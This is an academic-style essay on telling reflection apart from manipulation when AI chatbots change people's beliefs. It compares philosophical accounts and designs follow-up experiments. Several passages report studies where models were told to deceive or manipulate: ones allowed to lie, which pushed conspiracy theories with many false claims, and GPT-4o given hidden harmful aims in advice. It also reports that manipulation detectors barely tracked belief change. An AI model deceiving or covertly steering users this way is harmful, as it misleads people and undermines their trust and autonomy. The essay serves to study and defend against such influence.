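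In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at the influencer's intention. He starts from the idea that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. For example, people should believe what is true and pay attention to what is relevant. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. A sincere missionary with terrible arguments is therefore not manipulating anyone, because he is trying to lead people to what he thinks is the truth. A salesman who plays on customers' fears to sell a product he knows is useless is manipulating them.

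A chatbot may have no view of its own about what people should believe, so this applies most naturally to the people who wrote its instructions. If the operator behind the memo knows that the landings happened, the operator is manipulating the woman. In the tram case, the company's managers are manipulating the voter if they suspect that the two studies are right, but not if they honestly consider the studies worthless and left them out as irrelevant. The conversation and the voter's resulting belief are identical either way.

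Noggle's account explains well what the company did wrong, if it did anything wrong. But because the account is about the company's conduct, it can't tell us whether the voter's new belief came from her own reflection. The company's sincerity did not make her reasoning any better informed. Someone who is certain of a false theory and builds a chatbot to spread it manipulates nobody in Noggle's sense, yet could change thousands of minds with a method that works regardless of whether the theory is true.

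### Where the verdicts differ

| Account | The rod | The memo | The tram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mele | Her or his own judgment, adequately informed | Judgment at work on forged evidence | Unclear, since important evidence is missing |
| Christman | Probably no alienation | Alienation | Varies from voter to voter |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Responsive to reasons | Responsive only if the process excludes the chatbot | Same as the memo, though true claims limit the chatbot |
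| Williams | Belief survives | Belief goes | Depends on the missing studies |
| Cohen's worry about origins | Weak, because he can check | Strong | Moderate until she has heard the other side |
| Truth and evidence first | Good | Bad | Depends on the full evidence |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Rational persuasion | Manipulation | Manipulation if the selection misrepresents the evidence |
| Noggle | Persuasion, if the operator is sincere | Manipulation, if the operator knows the truth | Depends on what the company believes |

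On nearly all the accounts, the rod conversation is good and the memo conversation is bad, though the reasons differ. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the two conversations differ in every relevant feature at once. The rod conversation was accurate, its conclusion was true and its operator was presumably sincere, while the memo conversation had none of these features, so cases like these can't show which of them matters.

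If the man's chatbot had invented the rod, and the flag had stood out for some other reason, he would still have reached the truth about the landings. Someone who cares only about true conclusions would be satisfied. But the man's evidence would be as worthless as the memo, and on Williams's test he might well return to the hoax when he found out the rod was invented, so debunking can be shaping even when the debunker is right.

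The accounts disagree mainly about the tram case, which is probably the most common of the three in ordinary life. Advertisers, campaigners and lawyers mostly say true things to support a conclusion that somebody else chose. The accounts differ on it because each bases its verdict on a different fact that the transcript doesn't contain: the voter's reactions, the quality of the studies or the company's state of mind.

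### Teaching and friendship

One objection is that other people shape us by design all the time, and we are usually glad they do. If design were enough to make a belief someone else's work, very few of our beliefs would be our own. A chemistry teacher, for example, decides in advance what her pupils will believe by the end of the year. She selects the facts, leaves out complications, and has power over the children, who have to be there. Williams calls much successful education "a benign form of seduction". He concedes that pupils usually begin under some coercion, and that a good teacher only replaces it with other powers of persuasion.

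The objection works against the view that a fixed aim disqualifies an influence, but not against a test of whether the influence depends on the truth. The teacher's aim is fixed for the year, but if chemists discovered that the textbook was wrong, the syllabus would eventually change. Her pupils can also do the experiment, read another book or ask another teacher. A chatbot instructed to defend one conclusion doesn't depend on the facts in a comparable way, unless whoever wrote the instructions based them on evidence and would revise them if the evidence changed. The researchers who ran the debunking dialogues arguably met this condition, since they were trying to correct beliefs that were mostly false, so in this respect an accurate debunking dialogue is quite like a lesson.

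Some teaching fails the same test. A school that teaches children to distrust every outside source takes away their means of finding out that it was wrong, yet its former pupils may be as satisfied as those of any other school.

Some early influence on children is also easier to accept than Beth's brainwashing. Beth already had values and a capacity to assess new ones, which the brainwashers bypassed. A small child has little of that capacity to bypass, and upbringing helps build it. Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* attributes a related distinction to Fischer, made in a debate about manipulation and determinism. Fischer holds that someone can be responsible for what they do even if another being designed them at the start of their life, but not if that being manipulates them directly at the time. Persuasive dialogues with adults are closer in timing to direct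 manipulation, though they work through the person's reasoning instead of replacing it.

Friends shape us with less of a plan. After ten years of friendship, two people may share opinions about music, politics and how to treat their parents, and neither could say who held them first. The influence runs both ways, and each has seen the other be wrong. Most people who reflected on such a history would keep the opinions. But suppose one of them had been working for a political party from the start and had cultivated the friendship to change the other's vote. Even if every argument had been honest, the other would have a reason to go back over the arguments, because a friend who mentions only what helps the party leaves things out, and finding the omissions would take some work.

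## Follow-up measures that could separate reflection from shaping

Months after a dialogue, researchers could ask participants to go back over the AI's arguments and judge which ones hold up, as someone might after discovering that a friend had a hidden purpose. But a measure can separate reflection from shaping only if the two kinds of change tend to produce different results.

### How much a result can show

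Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{reflection}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{shaping}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{reflection})}{P(\text{shaping})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{reflection})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{shaping})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that reflection and shaping are equally likely at the start, and that 80% of people approve of the change after reflection and 70% after shaping. The ratio is 8 to 7, so a person's approval raises the probability of reflection from 50% to only 53%. Suppose researchers then tell people how the model changed their minds, and 75% of those who reflected keep the new belief, compared with 25% of those the model shaped. The ratio for keeping the belief is 3 to 1, so keeping it raises the probability of reflection from 50% to 75%, and giving it up lowers the probability to 25%.

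Two measures, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1, would together raise the probability from 50% to 90%, but only if they are independent. If stubborn people pass both, the second adds little evidence.

Deliberative polling suggests that persistence does poorly by this standard. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree with each other, and answers the same survey before and after. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed 523 American voters who had spent a long weekend doing this in Dallas in 2019. The voters' views on 26 highly partisan proposals changed significantly that weekend. Ten months later, the views had largely reverted, and the effect relative to a control group of 844 seemed to have disappeared.

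Few people would describe that weekend of deliberation as shaping, yet its effects on policy views faded. One-sided debunking dialogues still had most of their effect after two months. The topics and intervals differ, so this doesn't show that the effects of deliberation are less durable. But a good discussion can evidently change people's minds without the change lasting.

### Telling people how the model changed their minds

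The most direct measure is a disclosure test. Two months after the dialogue, participants rate the belief again. A random half then read the instructions the model had received and a list of the claims it got wrong, while the other half read a text of equal length about how language models work. Neither group reads a new argument about the belief. Everyone then rates the belief again, and ideally once more a week later, when they have less reason to give the answer they think the researchers want. Because researchers assign the disclosure at follow-up, earlier dropout can't bias the comparison between the two groups.

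This comes close to Williams's test of whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had acquired it. The meaning of the result depends on what there is to disclose. If the model's case was accurate, people who accepted it for its reasons should mostly keep the belief. If the model invented its main evidence, they should move back towards their original view. If most people keep the belief in both cases, they probably aren't relying on the evidence. If most drop it in both cases, they are probably reacting to learning that somebody was steering them.

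The corrective conversations of 2026 combined disclosure with counterarguments, so other experiments are better evidence of what disclosure does alone. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which biased autocomplete suggestions moved writers' attitudes towards the AI's position. Warning people about the bias, beforehand or afterwards, made no difference. This looks like shaping, but most participants had not noticed the bias or its influence on them, and someone can accept that an assistant was biased and still think it did not affect their opinion. A disclosure therefore has to identify what the AI contributed to that person's view.

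Disclosure can also lower belief when the arguments are sound. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. Each talked with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to correct the misconception truthfully. Some first read a warning that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning reduced the correction by 28% (16% to 40%), although the model's instructions were the same. People who read it also wrote more and argued more.

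That warning came before the conversation and was designed to arouse partisan suspicion, so a plain description two months later might provoke less resistance. To measure that resistance, researchers need to give the disclosure both to people who had an accurate dialogue and to people whom a model misled.

Debriefing studies give some idea of how often people keep a false belief after researchers reveal that they planted it. In *Unringing the bell*, a study of false memories, 52% of participants believed that an invented event had happened. Right after the debriefing, 6.8% still did, and three days later, 8% did.

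Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, showed each participant two of four fake news stories about COVID-19 and then explained that the stories were invented. A week later, 1,547 of these people rated the truthfulness of all four stories on a 0–100 scale. The debunked stories averaged 18.9, and the fake stories they had never seen averaged 22.1. One story was much harder to correct. It claimed that the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had previously worked with Cambridge Analytica, a firm known for misusing personal data. About 28% of people believed this at first. At the end of the follow-up, after researchers had again told everyone it was false, about 22% said they still believed it. The two questions differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

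These results suggest that the invented figure of 25% could be far too high or far too low. In *Unringing the bell*, only about one in eight of the false beliefs survived the debriefing. If shaped beliefs survived disclosure at that rate, and 75% of people who had reflected kept their belief, then keeping the belief would raise the probability of reflection from 50% to about 85%. If shaped beliefs survived as often as the belief about the app did, keeping the belief would be no evidence of reflection. The debriefings also gave people correct information, so disclosure alone would probably remove fewer false beliefs.

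### Presenting the strongest opposing case

Participants in a debunking dialogue hear mainly one side. Weeks later, some of them could talk with a model that makes the best honest case for the belief they gave up, others with a model that makes a deliberately weak case for it, and the rest about an unrelated topic. People who reflected should be persuaded more by the strong case than by the weak one. They should also change their views more on an open question, such as whether a tram line would reduce traffic, than on a settled one, such as whether the moon landings happened. People whom the first model shaped are more likely to agree with the second, however good its case is.

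The weak case is essential because people who hold firm could just be stubborn. The first dialogue might have left them with ready-made replies or a distrust of anyone who disagrees. They would then resist both cases equally, and researchers who used only one case might mistake this resistance for reflection.

The opposing model also has to be honest. When Costello and colleagues allowed newer models to lie, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised uncertain people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points, and between 41% and 89% of their claims supporting the theories were false. Even a careful person would probably be persuaded by such claims if they couldn't check them.

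Researchers can also compare a chatbot's influence with that of deliberative polls, in which people hear all sides of an issue. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with a chatbot or, in the control group, talk with it about travel. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls. On average, the policy conversations tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls had, and the control conversations did not.

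The match was only partial, because the deliberative polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale, while the chatbots left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar changes of opinion can come from different mechanisms. A chatbot could push people towards the view that informed citizens tend to reach, without helping them understand it. The comparison is better for checking whether a model has a slant than for finding out how any one person changed their mind.

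### Refuting one reason

A belief that depends on reasons should weaken when one of them fails, by about as much as that reason had supported it. Suppose the man with the moon-landing theory went from 80% to 20% confidence in the hoax because of two independent reasons: the rod that held out the flag, and the number of people who would have had to keep the secret. His odds went from 4 to 1 in favour of the hoax to 4 to 1 against, a factor of 16. If each reason contributed a factor of 4, learning that there was no rod should raise his confidence to 50%. If the rod contributed only a factor of 1.5, his confidence should rise to about 27%.

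Researchers would first ask him how much each reason matters to him, then refute one and compare his new rating with the prediction. If he stayed at 20%, the rod was probably not supporting his belief, whatever he had said. If he returned to 80%, he had probably been relying on the chatbot's word for everything.

Both results have innocent explanations. An error about the rod is a good reason to doubt the chatbot's other claims, so a large change in belief may be sensible. If the belief doesn't change, the cause may be an ordinary fault of memory. Greene and Murphy describe the continued influence effect, in which information still affects people's memory of an event after its source has withdrawn it. This happens even when nobody is trying to persuade them.

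Honest researchers can only refute false claims, which also creates a practical problem. In the debunking dialogues with standard GPT-4o, conversations averaged about 12.6 checkable claims, of which 4.5% were false. If the errors were scattered at random, about 44% of conversations would contain at least one. Far fewer would contain an error in a claim the participant considered important.

### Having people explain the belief without help

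At the start of the follow-up, participants could write why they hold the belief and then answer a standard objection, with pasting disabled. Raters who don't know which dialogue each person had would score the answers. People who reflected should be able to give relevant reasons in their own words and perhaps connect them with things the model never mentioned. More of the people whose beliefs were shaped would state the conclusion with little support or repeat the model's phrases.

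Asking people to explain a changed belief months later can support a claim of reflection much better than it can refute one, because people who thought carefully often remember their conclusion but forget how they reached it. Suppose 30% of people who had reflected could give a good explanation after two months, but only 5% of those the model had shaped could. A good explanation would raise the probability that someone had reflected from 50% to 86%, while a poor one would lower it only to 42%.

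Educated people also write better explanations, so researchers should compare each answer with one the same person wrote before the dialogue. A more serious weakness is that people can explain a belief very well even when the evidence for it is false. The woman who was convinced by an invented memo that the moon landing was a hoax could fluently explain what the memo said and why it mattered.

Research on deliberation has a more structured way to check whether people's conclusions fit their reasons. In the DRI survey, respondents rate a list of considerations and rank several policy options before and after a discussion. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) uses the same format in an experiment on AI agents. With human participants, researchers could check whether the ratings and rankings changed together. If a voter now ranks a tram line first but is no more convinced than before that it would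 reduce traffic or bring any other benefit, her ratings don't explain the change. A match between ratings and rankings would be less informative, because a chatbot that argues for the tram supplies both the considerations and the conclusion.

### Recording people's standards beforehand

A few weeks before the dialogue, researchers could include questions about influence in a long questionnaire on other subjects. They could ask participants whether they would accept an AI that has instructions to change their mind, leaves out evidence for the other side or appeals to their fears. They could also ask what evidence would change participants' minds on several topics. At follow-up, researchers would compare the conversation with these answers.

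These questions are about methods, so people can't answer them simply by rejecting a conclusion they dislike. If someone approves of a conversation that broke a rule they had set, the influence may have produced the approval. Their approval is stronger evidence of reflection if the conversation followed their rules.

However, people's general principles may be stricter than their judgments of particular cases. Someone might reject any AI that tries to change people's minds and then sincerely value an accurate conversation with one. Their earlier standards may also have been poor. Answering the questions in advance could make people wary, as the warning about political bias did, so only a randomly chosen half of participants should do so.

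Consent forms are a crude version of this measure. In their promoting and debunking experiments, Costello and colleagues warned participants on the consent form that information in the study might be inaccurate. Agreeing to that is very different from agreeing that a chatbot may invent evidence about a theory you have just described to it.

People seem forgiving towards researchers after a debriefing, but that may not mean they approve of what the AI did to their opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), a study of a biased writing assistant, 1,469 participants completed a paid debriefing that explained the design and results. The 839 who left comments were "exceptionally positive". However, the researchers had asked for feedback on the experiment, so the comments may only show that people enjoyed the study.

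### What people do outside the survey

Researchers could offer participants articles from both sides and record which ones they open, or test them months later on facts that the conversation didn't cover. People who have started to think about a question should be more willing to look at evidence that could prove them wrong. How much people read matters less, since believers in a conspiracy theory may spend many hours reading about it.

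Fishkin and colleagues found some evidence of independent learning. The Dallas discussions did not cover which party controlled each house of Congress, and participants knew no more about this right after the weekend than before it, but they knew more ten months later. They were also more likely than the control group to say they were following the presidential campaign closely. A year after the event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants, compared with 3.8 in the control group.

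Fishkin and colleagues interpret these differences as a civic awakening. The knowledge result supports this better than the voting result, because participants had learned facts that the discussions did not cover. Successful propaganda could also produce a large shift towards one candidate. The participants had been willing to spend a weekend talking about politics, so they may have differed from the control group from the start. The two groups did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

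The mock social media posts that Costello and colleagues collected show another problem with using behaviour as a measure. The share of people who said they would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after dialogues that debunked it, but rose by less than 9 points after dialogues with Claude and Grok that promoted it. This difference was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved in the direction the model argued for. The posts must therefore reflect something besides belief, so they would be a poor way to tell how a belief arose.

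### Moving a matched group the other way

A high score on any of these measures means little without a comparison. If 75% of people keep a true belief after disclosure, we need to know how many would keep a false one. Researchers can find out by randomly assigning undecided people to dialogues that argue for opposite conclusions, as Costello and colleagues did.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as encouraging risky investments, and in others it had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user. The researchers measured beliefs only before and right after the conversation, so the study can't show whether the two kinds of influence would look different months later.

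Shen and colleagues' study shows that researchers can't skip the follow-up and look for manipulation in the transcripts instead. The team ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, which gave nine scores for each conversation. Eight of the scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. The researchers point out that the methods may still be good at detecting manipulative language, because such language does not always change people's beliefs.

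Comparing a true conclusion with a false one has a weakness. People may defend the true belief better because it has more support, not because they reflected more. Researchers can test for this by adding a group in which the model argues for the *true* conclusion with invented evidence, as in the case of the invented rod. If that group does as well on a measure as people who heard sound evidence, the measure responds to the truth of the conclusion rather than the quality of the influence.

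### A study that combines the measures

One feasible study would use harmless factual questions that have a clear answer but leave many people unsure, such as whether goldfish forget everything within seconds (they don't). Researchers would first use a questionnaire to record some participants' standards. A few weeks later, they would randomly assign participants to one of four dialogues.

- The *sound* dialogue gives accurate evidence for the true answer and mentions the best evidence against it.
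- The *invented-evidence* dialogue argues for the true answer with made-up studies.
- The *false-answer* dialogue argues for the wrong answer.
- The *control* dialogue is about something else.

A randomly chosen half of the false-answer group would read a disclosure containing no new arguments and then rate the belief again. Everyone in the group would then receive a full correction before the session ended.

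The two-month follow-up would look like a survey by a different team, with a question about the focal belief among many others. Costello and colleagues did something partly similar when they followed up their study of the first attempt on Donald Trump's life, opening a survey about a later event to a pool of people that included all the earlier participants. Greene and Murphy, by contrast, note that their participants could easily connect the follow-up with the original study, which may have made them more suspicious of the stories.

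Participants would rate the belief, explain it and choose articles to read. A random half of the sound and invented-evidence groups would then read the disclosure, while the other half read a neutral text. Everyone would then rate the belief again. In the invented-evidence group, some people could first learn that just one of the studies was made up, which would give researchers an error to refute. By the end of the session, everyone who had heard invented evidence would know it was invented and would have read the real evidence.

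The survey after ten months would check whether participants still remembered the disclosure, because people can remember a claim but forget that somebody discredited it, which Greene and Murphy describe as a sleeper effect. Participants would then hear either the strong or the weak opposing case, followed by a final explanation of the whole study.

| When | Comparison | Expected after reflection | Expected after shaping |
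|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Sound and invented evidence | Similar change, since people can't check the studies | Similar change |
| Two months | Written reasons | Relevant, in the person's own words | Thin or copied from the model |
| Two months | Disclosure and neutral text | Belief falls only if the evidence was bad | Belief falls, or stays, whatever the evidence |
| Two months | One made-up study and all of them | Larger fall when all are false | About the same fall |
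| Ten months | Belief since the disclosure | No return to discredited reasons | Drift back towards the model's conclusion |
| Ten months | Strong and weak opposing cases | Strong case moves people more | Both move people equally |

The first row has no diagnostic value, although a persuasion experiment would normally report that result first.

The study would need about 2,100 participants, which is not unusually large. This assumes that changes in ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, close to the 22 that Shen and colleagues found right after their conversations. If 200 people returned in each half of the sound-evidence and invented-evidence groups, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference between the disclosure's effects in the two groups. At the 68% return rate of the first *Science* experiment, each of these two groups would need about 590 people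 at the start. The control group would also have 590, and the false-answer group would have 300.

Researchers would analyze everyone in their original groups, weight the returning participants to account for dropout, and report results under pessimistic assumptions about those who didn't return. These steps matter most when comparing the group given sound evidence with the group given invented evidence, because different kinds of people might drop out of each.

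The results would also provide the first real estimates of the likelihood ratios, though these would probably be too small, because the quality of a dialogue doesn't fully determine how each person changed their mind. Some people who heard the sound case would have agreed with anything fluent, and some who heard invented studies might later have looked up the question and found real evidence. Suppose reflection produced 80% of the lasting changes in the sound group and 20% in the invented-evidence group. If 75% of people who reflected keep the belief after disclosure, compared with 25% of those who did not, the rates would be 65% in the sound group and 35% in the invented-evidence group. The estimated ratio would then be 1.9, when the true ratio is 3.

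### Planting false beliefs and delaying the debriefing

The most informative experiment would be to mislead people about something important, leave them alone for ten months and then ask what they believe. This would be unethical because they might act on the belief or pass it on, and consent to receiving information that "might not be accurate" does not cover those risks.

Researchers can easily overlook that even a short delay in correcting a false belief may leave some participants uncorrected. If they gave 400 people a false belief and planned to correct it after two months, dropout like that in the first *Science* experiment would leave about 128 of them without the correction. Messaging the correction to everyone would help, but some people would not read it.

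Greene and Murphy faced this problem in 2020. Leaving some participants without a debriefing would have been the cleanest way to measure its effect, but they were unwilling to let anyone go on believing false stories about a pandemic. Instead, they showed people half of the stories at first and the other half a week later, so the unseen stories could serve as the comparison. Shen and colleagues, who had an ethics board's approval to deceive participants, avoided dangerous topics and revealed the hidden aims at the end of the session.

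A debriefing also has to be specific. Greene and Murphy report that a general statement is usually not enough to remove a false belief, yet fewer than a quarter of the misinformation papers in a recent six-year period reported a specific debriefing. Even after a careful debriefing, people can still believe a plausible false story, as happened with the one about the contact-tracing app. Researchers should test their corrections in a small pilot before they plant any false stories.

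The goldfish study reduces these risks but does not eliminate them. Researchers would correct the false answer before anyone left the first session. People in the invented-evidence group would hold a true belief for bad reasons for two months, and those who never came back might repeat the made-up studies to others. That seems acceptable for goldfish but would not be for vaccines, where people who discovered that a study was invented could come to distrust the real ones.

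This caution limits what researchers can learn from experiments about the beliefs that matter most. To study those beliefs, they could run the disclosure test on consenting people whom chatbots have already misled in ordinary use. Without random assignment, it would be harder to tell what the chatbot had caused. But the false belief would already exist, and the disclosure would be the first step in correcting it.
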